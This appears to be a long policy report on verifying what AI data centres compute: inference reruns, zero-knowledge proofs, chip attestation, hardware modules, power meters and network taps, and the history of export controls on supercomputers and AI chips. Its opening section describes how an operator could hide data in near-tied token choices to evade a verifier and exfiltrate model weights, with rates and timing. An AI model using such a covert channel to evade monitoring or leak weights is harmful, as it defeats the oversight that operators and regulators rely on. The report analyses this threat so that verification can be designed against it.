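A verifier that cannot repeat the work exactly has to accept near matches. *DiFR* (2025) treats the comparison as a statistical test. The operator declares the model, the number format, the settings for choosing words and the random seed (the starting number for the program's random choices). The verifier runs the model on the recorded text and scores how far the results differ. It then decides whether ordinary rounding could explain the score or the operator probably used a different model or settings. A stricter threshold catches more deviations but causes more false alarms.

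An operator can hide messages within the tolerance. A language model usually chooses each token at random from several likely ones. A verifier who knows the seed can repeat nearly all of these choices. But when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference could decide which one is chosen, so the verifier has to accept both. The operator can then choose one token to signal 0 and the other to signal 1, and the customer would still see a normal answer.

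This method could be used to smuggle out a model's weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied this threat on models with 3 to 30 billion weights in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Using their results for a 30-billion-weight model, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that a verifier with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 limits hidden information to about 0.1 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits without any check.

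The same paper considers a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens a second. At a tenth of a bit per token, the cluster's answers could carry 40 megabits of hidden data a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. At the same rate per token, the hall of 10,000 chips, generating 5 million tokens a second in total, could leak 500 kilobits a second. Leaking a 70-billion-weight model that the operator had secretly trained there would take 26 days. The same channel could instead carry about 31,000 tokens of hidden text a second, at two bytes per token.

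These are worst cases, in which the cluster is fully busy and the operator controls every answer. They still show that a tolerance strict enough to identify the declared model may be too loose to keep a secret model inside the cluster. With the gateway in place, the other channels the paper considers are much smaller. For example, an operator that faked hardware failures at the normal rate could signal only about one kilobit a day across the 200,000-GPU cluster. Exact reruns would close the largest channel, which is a strong reason to require operators to record their batch sizes and software versions.

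### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could make the second cluster unnecessary. It is a mathematical proof that a calculation was done correctly, and others can check it without seeing the secret inputs. The operator could prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights.

Generating a proof is slow even for inference. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single forward pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. An A100 working at half its rated speed would run the same pass without a proof in about a third of a second, so the proof takes more than 2,000 times as long.

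Proving only a sample of requests could make this method practical. In Cankaya's example, an operator with 200,000 GPUs assigns 100 of them to proofs and completes about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeds, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. He estimates that proofs for a model 100 times larger would each take ten times the resources. The estimate assumes that a trend measured on models of up to 13 billion weights continues to more than a trillion.

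Another problem is that the proofs work with whole numbers, so zkLLM proves the result of a slightly altered model. The alteration hardly affects the quality of the text, but the proved result may not exactly match the operator's original answer. The verifier would again need a tolerance unless the proof also reproduced the GPU's rounding, which Cankaya calls an open problem.

Training is much harder to prove. Shavit judged in 2023 that cryptographic proofs were too inefficient for the largest runs, and a estimate based on zkLLM's speed suggests why. A training step in the 70-billion-weight run processes 4 million tokens and includes a backward pass. If each operation took as long to prove as in zkLLM, proving one step would take an A100 about 290 days. If proving time grew only with the square root of the model's size, as Cankaya assumes for inference, it would still take about four months.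 Under these two assumptions, proving 3,000 of the run's 3.75 million steps would take 10,000 A100s 38 to 88 days, while the training itself took 18 days.

These training figures are extrapolated from figures for inference, and better methods could lower them considerably. The operator might prove smaller pieces, such as the gradient from a single text, but it would then have to prove that it had combined the pieces correctly. Until such proofs require much less computation, a verifier that wants to check a large training run will have to repeat parts of it on a second cluster.

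## Whether either side can trust the measuring equipment

Someone has to build the taps, meters and second clusters. The verifier fears forged readings, for example from a power meter that leaves out a secret training run. The operator fears that the equipment might also copy model weights and customers' conversations for a foreign intelligence service, or contain a hidden off-switch that lets a rival shut down the hall in a crisis.

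Each side has reason to distrust measuring equipment that the other controls. An operator can make its own meters report anything, but using the verifier's meters means letting a rival's electronics into the operator's data centre. The measurements could come from the accelerator, from a secure module beside it, or from sensors on the power and network cables. The table compares these options, largely following the judgements of Baker and colleagues.

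| Instrument | What the verifier must trust | What it can reveal | Fits existing chips? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's ordinary telemetry | The operator's software | How hard the chip is working | Yes | In use |
| Chip's signed statements | The secrecy of its key, and its manufacturer | Identity and firmware; in principle, code and data | Recent chips only | Identity checks in use, workload records at an early stage |
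| Secure module | The module's design, factory and casing | Data going in and out of the chip | Partly | Mostly proposals |
| Power meter | The meter and its wiring | Energy use and its rhythm | Yes | Meters exist, but tests are small |
| Network tap | The tap, and that no cable bypasses it | Questions, answers and files, perhaps gradients | Yes at the building's edge, harder between chips | Taps exist, but the analysis is unfinished |

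### A key inside the chip

Ordinary telemetry reaches the verifier through the operator's software, which can change it on the way. Attestation makes such changes detectable. It is a signed statement by the chip about its identity or its software, and it typically works like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and records the matching public key. Only the secret key can produce the chip's signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.
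2. When the chip starts up, it calculates hashes of its own firmware.
3. The verifier sends a new random number, and the chip signs the number and the hashes together.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the manufacturer's list of approved firmware.

Nvidia runs an online service for these checks and supplies the reference lists. Its Fleet Intelligence software uses the service, but the trade publication Converge Digest reports that the software's attestation covers only Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin. If the hall contains H100s, the software would report their power and temperature without checking their signatures, even though H100s can sign.

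A valid signature proves only that somebody used the right key. The verifier also has to believe that nobody has copied the key, that the manufacturer's firmware reports accurately, and that the manufacturer has not signed a special version of the firmware for its own government. A Chinese inspector checking American chips in an American data center would have little reason to believe that no such version exists.

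Knowing a chip's identity and firmware does not reveal which model it has been running. Baker and colleagues describe an extension in which approved firmware records the code and data of each job and signs a certificate stating, for example, that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset. The chip would not start with any other firmware, so the operator could not avoid recording a job by replacing the firmware. This would be more informative than any outside sensor because the firmware observes the computation itself. A limited open-source version exists. The firmware would still have to recognise weights and data that the operator had disguised.

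Researchers with physical access to hardware have repeatedly broken protections of this kind. An operator that owns the building has physical access to all 10,000 chips, as much time as it likes, and probably some spare chips to practise on. Once it has extracted a chip's key, it can sign any statement in that chip's name. Attestation therefore still needs seals, cameras and inspectors to check for signs that someone has opened the hardware.

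Some weaknesses cannot be fixed with a software update, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust, although they noted that iPhones had become much harder to break into over the years.

Security features can protect the operator's secrets as well. With confidential computing, both sides send encrypted data to a chip that decrypts it only for a program they have both examined. The chip releases only the program's result. A verifier could test a model without seeing its weights, and the operator could not prepare the model for the test questions, because it would not see them. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. But an operator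 that houses the chip could read the questions by breaking the chip's protections, and a verifier that houses it could get the weights the same way.

### The dispute over the H20

The manufacturer's control of the firmware worries operators too. A chip that runs only firmware signed by its manufacturer would also run a signed update that disabled it.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a system. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed mature location and remote-shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips. It asked Nvidia for an explanation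 and supporting documents.

Nvidia denied the allegation the next day, as Qian (2025) reported in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a longer reply, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by 6 August, according to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025). He argues that an off-switch built into a chip is a permanent flaw that hackers could also use. His example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. He also rejects the comparison with "find my phone", because that is optional software that the user controls.

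Reber's argument is strong against a secret off-switch but weaker against an openly documented one that works only if several governments agree. His denial also could not settle the matter for Beijing, because an H20 has tens of billions of transistors and a buyer has no practical way to check them all. But the regulator's statement, as TRT World quotes it, relied on what experts had said and did not describe any test of the chip.

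The statement also combined two claims, one much more plausible than the other. Finding a chip's rough location takes little more than a chip that can sign a reply, but shutting it down remotely requires a function that nobody has publicly shown the H20 to have. The regulator did not invent the idea. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses finding diverted chips and deactivating them in countries under export controls.

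In August 2025 Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In January 2026 they restricted imports of the more powerful H200. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that experts suggested motives including security, support for Chinese chipmakers and leverage in trade talks. The restrictions are therefore poor evidence that Beijing had found a backdoor, or even believed there was one. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China, according to Eastland.

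American policy has given foreign operators more to worry about, though it does not yet require an off-switch. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act did not require remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026). But Infobae reports that Representative Foster plans to propose operating licences next year, which each advanced chip would have to check. Foreign operators could reasonably regard such a licence as an off-switch, because the US government could withhold it.

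Nvidia's position has also changed. When it announced its monitoring software, Nvidia again denied that its GPUs had tracking hardware or kill switches, and the software can only read a machine's state. But Reber had defended such software partly because customers could choose whether to use it, and the foreign cloud companies that must now install it no longer have that choice.

### Secure modules and licences

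One way to rely less on the accelerator's manufacturer is to move the security functions into a separate module. Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put a secure processor next to the accelerator, inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor would check the data going in and out against agreed rules. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could change the rules without replacing the hardware.

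A separate module can be much easier to secure than an accelerator. Designers of fast chips often sacrifice some security for speed, but a module can be simple, and both governments can study its design before anyone makes it. The strongest version would have to monitor all the traffic between chips. Baker and colleagues point out that this would require redesigning networking hardware that manufacturers often package with the accelerator. A module farther from the chip could fit existing servers but would monitor less of that traffic.

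Early FlexHEG proposals emphasised a lock that stops a server from working unless it follows the rules. Such a lock could control chips in a data centre the verifier has never found, because they would stop working without a valid licence. It would not affect older chips without locks or chips made in a secret factory.

The operator also fears a lock, because others could use it to shut down its chips. The parties could require several governments to approve any shutdown, but an operator might expect those governments to side with its rival. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the operator issue the licences itself, from a few designated chips whose communications the verifier monitors. Chips in a hidden cluster would need licences too, so their requests would reveal the cluster to the verifier, but the verifier could not refuse them. The operator would still need spare licensing chips in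 a secure place, in case someone sabotaged the first ones.

### Meters and taps on the cables

Sensors outside the chip do not depend on its keys or firmware, and they can monitor hardware that was not designed to support an agreement. But the verifier has to infer what the chip is doing from their readings, with the errors already described for power meters. A tap also needs either unencrypted traffic or the keys to decrypt the traffic later.

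The sensors could contain hidden functions. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design, perhaps one developed jointly. The operator could watch the devices being made, scan them on arrival and take a random sample apart. If the verifier has rigged 100 of the hall's 10,000 meters, dismantling about 300 gives the operator a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided it can recognise a rigged meter. The verifier would need its own inspections to check that the operator had not altered the meters after installation.

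The operator can also limit how much data a sensor sends out. A meter on the whole hall that reports five 16-bit readings a second sends 80 bits a second. An intruder who found a way to smuggle out the 70-billion-weight model through those readings would need more than 400 years. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped to a single chip took 10 million readings a second. At 16 bits each, that is 160 megabits a second, enough to carry the same model in about two hours. A slow meter therefore protects the weights well, but it misses much of the detail that makes workloads recognisable, and it could still leak a 256-bit encryption key in about three seconds.

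Fitting every accelerator with its own sensor would mean making and installing millions of sensors worldwide. Using one per server rack would be cheaper, but the readings would be less precise.

The second cluster, which reruns the operator's work, needs stricter protection because it holds the models and data themselves. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and run the computers while the operator controls the room around them. The operator could check every cable, block radio signals with metal shielding and make sure nobody leaves with a storage device.

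### Doing without chips that both sides trust

The taps and second cluster described in the previous section are part of a more ambitious claim, that rival states need no chip that both of them trust. The case for it is as follows:

1. Neither state can prove to the other that a complex chip contains nothing hidden.
2. Each state can obtain some equipment that it trusts itself.
3. Both can inspect simple analogue parts, such as optical splitters, which contain no software or logic.
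4. These parts can give each side a copy of everything that the other side's equipment sends out, so that it can check the output for itself.
5. Cross-checks can therefore replace trust in the other side's chips.

The first premise is the best supported. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip without altering the circuit layout, by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors. Arms-control researchers have spent decades trying to build electronics that two nuclear powers could both trust, but have succeeded only with very simple devices.

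The operator could cross-check the tap on the hall's outside cable. The verifier supplies the tap, so the operator fears that it will send out more than hashes. A splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of the tap's output. The operator calculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares them with that copy. Any added or altered bit produces a mismatch.

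The tap's light pulses could still carry a hidden message in their timing or wavelength. To remove it, a device belonging to the operator receives the hashes and resends them as new pulses, at times the operator chooses. The verifier can't be sure that this device leaves the hashes unchanged, so another splitter returns a copy to the tap for comparison.

Rerunning a large model is harder, because it takes fast, complex chips that the verifier may not trust. The verifier can give such a chip the declared model and inputs but withhold the operator's claimed answer. A much simpler device that the verifier trusts then compares the two answers. Without access to the claimed answer, a sabotaged chip has to do the calculation to match it.

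This safeguard is weaker if the operator's own country made the chip. The operator also supplies the model and the inputs, and could hide the claimed answer in them for the chip to retrieve. The verifier could ask the operator to convert its program to run on another manufacturer's chips. The verifier could also simulate the suspect chip on hardware it trusts, but one expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would take about 10,000 times as much computation as the original, so it would suit only very small samples.

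Cross-checks also fail if both sides' equipment has the same flaw. Two computers from different countries might use the same open-source code or a component from the same factory, and an attacker who knew of a weakness in it could deceive both. The parties would need independent suppliers for nearly everything, which is difficult because a few companies make most of the advanced parts. An operator could also practise its attacks on a copy of the system. But it would still have to defeat every check at once on the real one, and a single visible failure might expose it.

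Even if the cross-checks work, both sides have to trust that the splitters are where the plans show them, that no other cable or radio signal leaves the hall, and that nobody has replaced a device since the last inspection. People on site can check each of these, so they are easier to agree on than the contents of a chip. But the design only works if a state accepts cameras, guards and regular access to the building.

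The design also covers only the halls that the verifier knows about. To find a data centre that companies had built in secret with their government's help, the verifier would still have to track chips after they leave the factory.

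## Export licences that restrict what a computer may be used for

Since the 1980s, the United States has sold some of its most powerful computers abroad on condition that the buyer uses them only for approved purposes. Officials enforced these conditions through people at the site, paper records and the threat of refusing the next sale. They did not analyse power readings or rerun computations.

### Safeguards for supercomputers

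In the 1980s, American and Japanese companies made nearly all the world's supercomputers, and the two governments agreed to attach safeguards to exports. The US Export Administration Regulations of 1996 list the conditions that officials could write into a licence. The buyer could use the machine only for the activities named on the licence, and needed written permission to change the users or the uses. The strictest licences could add further duties:

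- The exporter kept representatives at the site, or readily available, to guide the buyer's security staff.
- The security staff controlled accounts and passwords, and decided who could use the machine.
- They could inspect any program before it ran, stop a run in progress and examine its output.
- They checked the usage logs every day and kept them for at least a year.
- The buyer let American officials visit and see the logs, including who had used the machine, for how long and for what project.

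In principle, this gives a verifier more information than most modern proposals do, because someone can read the programs. Reading them was practical because a supercomputer of that period had a limited number of users, whose jobs often ran for hours. The hall of 10,000 accelerators answers 864 million requests a day, which is too many for people to review.

The weak point was the people monitoring the computer's use. The security staff worked for the buyer, and the representatives worked for a company that hoped to sell the buyer another machine. They also had to recognise a forbidden program, which could be difficult because a weather model and a weapons code both calculate pressure and temperature cell by cell. An expert with the source code could tell them apart, but a maintenance engineer reading a list of job names might not.

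### India's weather computer

In the mid-1980s, India asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24, largely to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that it would help India design nuclear weapons, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. After long negotiations, the United States approved a smaller model, the X-MP/14, for a weather centre in New Delhi, and Cray delivered it in 1988. India accepted conditions that restricted how the centre could use the computer.

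The X-MP/14 had one processor and the X-MP/24 had two, so the American government was limiting the machine's speed as well as its use. A speed limit requires no monitoring after delivery, and adding one suggests that the government did not fully trust the use conditions.

There is no public evidence that India used the Cray for weapons. The declared use was unusually easy to supervise, because a weather centre has to produce forecasts on a schedule and anyone can see whether they appear. But forecasts do not show what the machine did during the rest of the day, so the United States depended on the logs and the people at the site to find that out.

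The controls also encouraged India to do without American machines. In 1988 the government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which completed its first parallel supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. India's main nuclear research centre, at Trombay, built its own parallel computers too, and no American licence restricted what they could run.

### The machines that reached Russian weapons laboratories

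By the mid-1990s, ordinary commercial servers were as fast as older supercomputers, and manufacturers complained that licensing cost them sales. The Clinton administration relaxed the rules in January 1996. Exporters could now sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) without a licence to civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including Russia, China and India. They still needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military or worked on nuclear weapons. By a loose comparison, an H100's speed is nearly 10,000 times the 7,000 MTOPS limit.

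This change made the exporter responsible for judging what kind of buyer it had. In autumn 1996, Silicon Graphics sold four computers without a licence to an institute of "technical physics" in Snezhinsk, one of Russia's two nuclear weapons design laboratories. The company said it had understood that the computers were for environmental work. IBM machines reached the other laboratory, in Sarov, through a Moscow dealer.

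The sales became public in January 1997, when Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that the laboratories had the computers and would use them to help maintain the nuclear arsenal without test explosions. No inspector had discovered this before he announced it. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003, more than six years after its sale, and paid about $1.2 million in criminal and civil penalties.

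The laboratories' work was not secret, so the exporters could have avoided these sales with a little research. In 1997 the Commerce Department put both laboratories on a public list of buyers to whom sales require a licence. This made the same mistake harder to repeat, but the list does not help when the buyer is an unknown trading company.

### What a visit could show

Late in 1997, Congress ordered the Commerce Department to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that American companies shipped to this group of countries. In these checks, called post-shipment verifications, an official visits the buyer after delivery to see whether the goods are where they should be.

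The General Accounting Office (GAO), the congressional auditor now called the Government Accountability Office, reported in 1998 that these visits generally established where a computer was but not how its owner used it. Specialists could learn more by examining the data inside the machine, but this would be expensive and intrusive, and the owner might still conceal a program. China had also refused to allow such visits.

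A visitor checking a licensed computer could confirm its model and serial number, ask who used it and see what was running at that moment. If the owner ran a forbidden program 5% of the time, a visitor who arrived unannounced and could recognise the program would have a 5% chance of seeing it run. The chance would be close to zero if the owner knew the date of the visit.

Usage logs could show past work only as the owner's staff had recorded it. If a user entered a weapons code as "ocean model", the log would list an ocean model and the hours it ran. To check the entry, a visiting inspector would need the program, its input and enough computing time to run it again. The 1996 licence conditions provided for daily logs and samples of data, but not for an independent rerun.

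In January 2004, GAO reported that post-shipment verification "provides limited assurance" of proper use. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, the Commerce Department approved 7,680 licences for dual-use exports to countries of concern and completed checks on 428 of them, or about 6%. The licences covered many kinds of goods besides computers. GAO found that officials often did not check the licence conditions during a visit and lacked the technical training to judge whether the buyer had met them. Some buyers did not know the conditions. A buyer could still get another licence after a bad result.

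More visits and better training would have solved some of these problems, but they would not have shown what a computer had calculated the month before.

### The January 2026 rule for the H200

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, changed how officials review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Officials previously presumed that they would refuse a licence. They now judge applications case by case, provided the exporter meets a list of conditions.

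The rule measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP, which is roughly its rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. That is below the limit of 21,000, but a B200's TPP of 36,000 is above it. The rule also sets a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

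The compulsory physical test takes place before export. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must confirm the speed, memory and interconnect bandwidth of the chips in each shipment, but it may test a representative sample instead of every chip. The test could catch an exporter that labelled a B200 as an H200, but it can't show how the chips will be used.

The conditions on use all rely on paperwork. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no prohibited party will get remote access to them. It must describe how the buyer screens its customers. It must also list any remote users located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies have their headquarters there. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone the application did not disclose.

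The last condition would be especially hard to enforce because an American exporter cannot see whether a buyer in Shanghai copies a file of model weights.

Another condition caps the total TPP of a product sent to China at half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. Checking this requires only the exporter's sales records, not information about what any chip does.

BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate". Mondaq (2026) reports that Congress was set to give it at least $10 million, about the price of 330 H100s at $30,000 each, to enforce limits on who uses these chips and for what. BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year, so officials could study each one closely, but each would still be the exporter's account of what the buyer intends. The rule has barely been tested in practice because China has itself restricted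 imports of the H200.

### Renting chips in another country

According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began renting computing power to Chinese companies.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence for some exports of advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs one if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

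"Large" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At the rate assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need about eight months to train the 70-billion-weight model. The threshold allows some substantial training but would be a serious obstacle to a company trying to build a frontier model. It is 7.6% of the capacity of a hall of 10,000 H100s.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", separate sites that operate as a single pool, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two linked buildings of its own. It is less clear how the rule applies if a customer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies and connects them with its own software. Each company would see only a customer below the threshold, and training methods that need little communication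 could make the arrangement worthwhile.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that later begins to provide restricted access needs permission to do so. Centres already providing such access when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions" (the rule, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

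A separate requirement applies to all shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt, but the exemption requires monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### What an exporter has to know

The data-centre control depends on the exporter's "knowledge", as the 1996 computer rules did. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company that deliberately avoids finding out can count as knowing. The November rule also requires the exporter to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. According to Holland & Knight and Katten, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use if the centre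 cannot or will not provide enough information.

This closes part of the gap exposed by the Silicon Graphics case, because an exporter can no longer treat a buyer's silence as reassurance. But the answers it gets may be false. Suppose a new company in Singapore rents 5,000 of the hall's chips and lets a Chinese developer use them. The rule covers this indirect access, but the operator may see only a Singaporean customer that pays its bills. An exporter that asked the right questions, kept the answers and saw no warning signs could plausibly argue that it did not know about the developer.

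Under the rule, the need for a licence depends mostly on who the customer is, not on what the customer computes. This is sensible for a regulator without access to the programs, since ownership leaves records in company registers and bank accounts. But it is also crude, because a Chinese hospital group that trains a large model to read scans needs the same licence as a developer of military software, while an American company's programs make no difference.

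One exemption also depends on declared use. Chinese companies can use any amount of computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a customer sees, if somebody files an online report. Holland & Knight quotes the condition that such systems be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose. Companies also train recommenders on accelerators, and power readings might not distinguish this from training a language model. To confirm that a system meets the condition, a verifier would need records of the models and the data, and would probably have to rerun computations.

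The table separates the kinds of evidence that each set of controls relies on.

| Control | Physical checks | Certified on paper | Left to the exporter's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest supercomputer licences | The machine, and sometimes its programs and output | Approved users and uses | Little, since officials reviewed each sale |
| Unlicensed computer sales, 1996–97 | None before the sale | The buyer's stated use | Whether the buyer was civilian |
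| January 2026 rule | Performance of sample chips before export | End uses, remote users, security and handling of weights | Whether the buyer's statements are believable |
| November 2026 data-centre control | None of the computation | Customer checks and reports on recommenders | Whether restricted companies will get more than 12 million TPP |

BIS's authority over computing services is also in dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to advise that providing computing power was outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over these services, which suggests that it thought it needed new legislation. It now says that supplying chips abroad mainly for a Chinese company's remote use has required a licence since 2023. Morrison Foerster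 calls such claims contestable.

The November rule also abolishes an earlier programme that let the United States review some foreign data centres on site. Under BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), approved centres had to accept these reviews in return for receiving chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The reviews could have been a good opportunity to test power meters or usage records. Malaysia may now collect some of this evidence itself. The Vanguard USA reports that the country's trade minister plans to require data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

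### Refusing the next shipment

A seller that cannot see the programs can still make misuse costly by threatening to stop selling. Let $G$ be what an operator gains by breaking a condition on use, $L$ the value of the future shipments it would lose, and $p$ the chance that the seller finds out. The threat deters an operator that cares only about these amounts if

$$pL > G$$

Suppose the seller checks 6% of its sales, as the Commerce Department did in 2000–2002, and every check reveals any misuse. To deter cheating, the value of the future shipments a buyer would lose if caught, $L$, must then be about 17 times the gain from cheating. The required ratio would have been much higher in practice, because the visits often did not test the licence conditions at all. GAO also found that a buyer could fail a check and still get another licence, so $L$ was sometimes close to zero.

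Refusing a later licence also cannot undo a computation that has already finished. In 1997, after American pressure, China returned a Sun Microsystems computer that had gone from a Hong Kong dealer to a military institute in Changsha, but the institute kept whatever it had learned from using the machine. Similarly, the hall could finish its 18-day training run long before a regulator reviewed the next order, and the operator would keep the weights.

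The threat of being cut off is strongest against an operator that needs a steady supply of American chips and has much to lose, such as a Malaysian cloud company that plans to double in size each year. Its government also has reason to cooperate, since BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under the export rules. The threat is much weaker against a state that is already building its own chips, as India did with supercomputers and China is doing with accelerators. It is weaker still if the buyer thinks the seller will cut it off anyway, because the buyer then loses nothing by cheating.

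## Why the Biological Weapons Convention got no verification protocol

The supercomputer licences restricted what one buyer could do with one machine. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 similarly restricts all work with microbes and toxins by every member state, but it has never had inspectors. In 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created an inspection system. It mainly argued that inspectors could not reliably tell permitted work from forbidden work, which is also the main doubt about verifying the use of AI chips.

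### A ban that depends on purpose

The convention's first article bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes" ("prophylactic" means preventing disease). It does this without a list of forbidden microbes, so a laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. The quantity helps to show the purpose. Doctors use botulinum toxin in minute doses, so a state with a tonne of it could not explain it as a medical supply.

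The convention's wording also covers microbes that nobody had engineered in 1972, whereas a fixed list would have let states work on anything it left out. But the wording requires an inspector to judge what the work is for.

It is hard to tell from the equipment whether a plant is making vaccines or weapons. A fermenter is a closed tank in which microbes grow in a warm, nutritious liquid. Workers can use one to grow a harmless strain of anthrax and collect a protein it releases, which goes into one kind of vaccine, or to grow a deadly strain and collect the spores for a weapon. The tank, pumps and nutrients can be the same. Later steps, such as drying spores into a fine powder, are more suspicious, but makers of some pesticides do that too.

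A weapons programme can also be small. With enough room and nutrients, one gram of bacteria that doubles every half hour becomes about a tonne in ten hours. A state can therefore keep a few vials in a freezer instead of a stockpile. Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, told a congressional hearing in July 2001 that a useful chemical arsenal takes many tons of agent but a comparable biological one takes pounds, and that the equipment fits in an ordinary building (House Committee on Government Reform, *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*, 2002).

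### From the expert review to the chairman's text

Under the convention, a state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The Soviet Union still ran a huge secret weapons programme after it joined. In 1979 anthrax broke out near one of its military sites in Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that there had been offensive weapons work in the city, but Russian diplomats repeated the meat story during the later protocol talks.

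By the early 1990s many governments wanted inspections. The United States blocked negotiations in 1991 because it thought an international body could not verify compliance, but it accepted a technical study. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts known as VEREX examined 21 possible measures. The group found that no single measure would be enough but that some could strengthen the convention, especially in combination. Supporters of a protocol took this as proof that useful measures existed. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) calls the results "vague and inconclusive". Both readings were possible because VEREX did not establish how often any combination of measures would catch a violator.

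The Clinton administration dropped the American objection to negotiations, and talks began in 1995. In March 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise text of about 210 pages. It would have worked as follows:

1. Each state would declare certain activities every year, including biodefence (research on protection against biological weapons), high-containment laboratories, work with listed microbes and some production plants.
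2. International staff would visit randomly chosen declared sites. A state would receive at most seven of these visits a year, each by up to four people for up to two days. The host would decide what they could see, and they could not take samples.
3. If a declaration seemed wrong or incomplete, other states could ask questions and eventually seek a visit to clarify it.
4. A state that suspected a violation could request a challenge investigation, either of a particular site or of a suspicious outbreak or attack.

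Random visits would have been rare. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) calculates that 3.6% of declared sites would receive one each year, assuming 2,500 such sites worldwide. If every site had the same chance each year, each would have about a 31% chance of being visited at least once in ten years.

### The American case

On 25 July 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley, the head of the American delegation, rejected the protocol text "even with changes". He said it would "not improve our ability to verify BWC compliance" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001)). He gave three main reasons.

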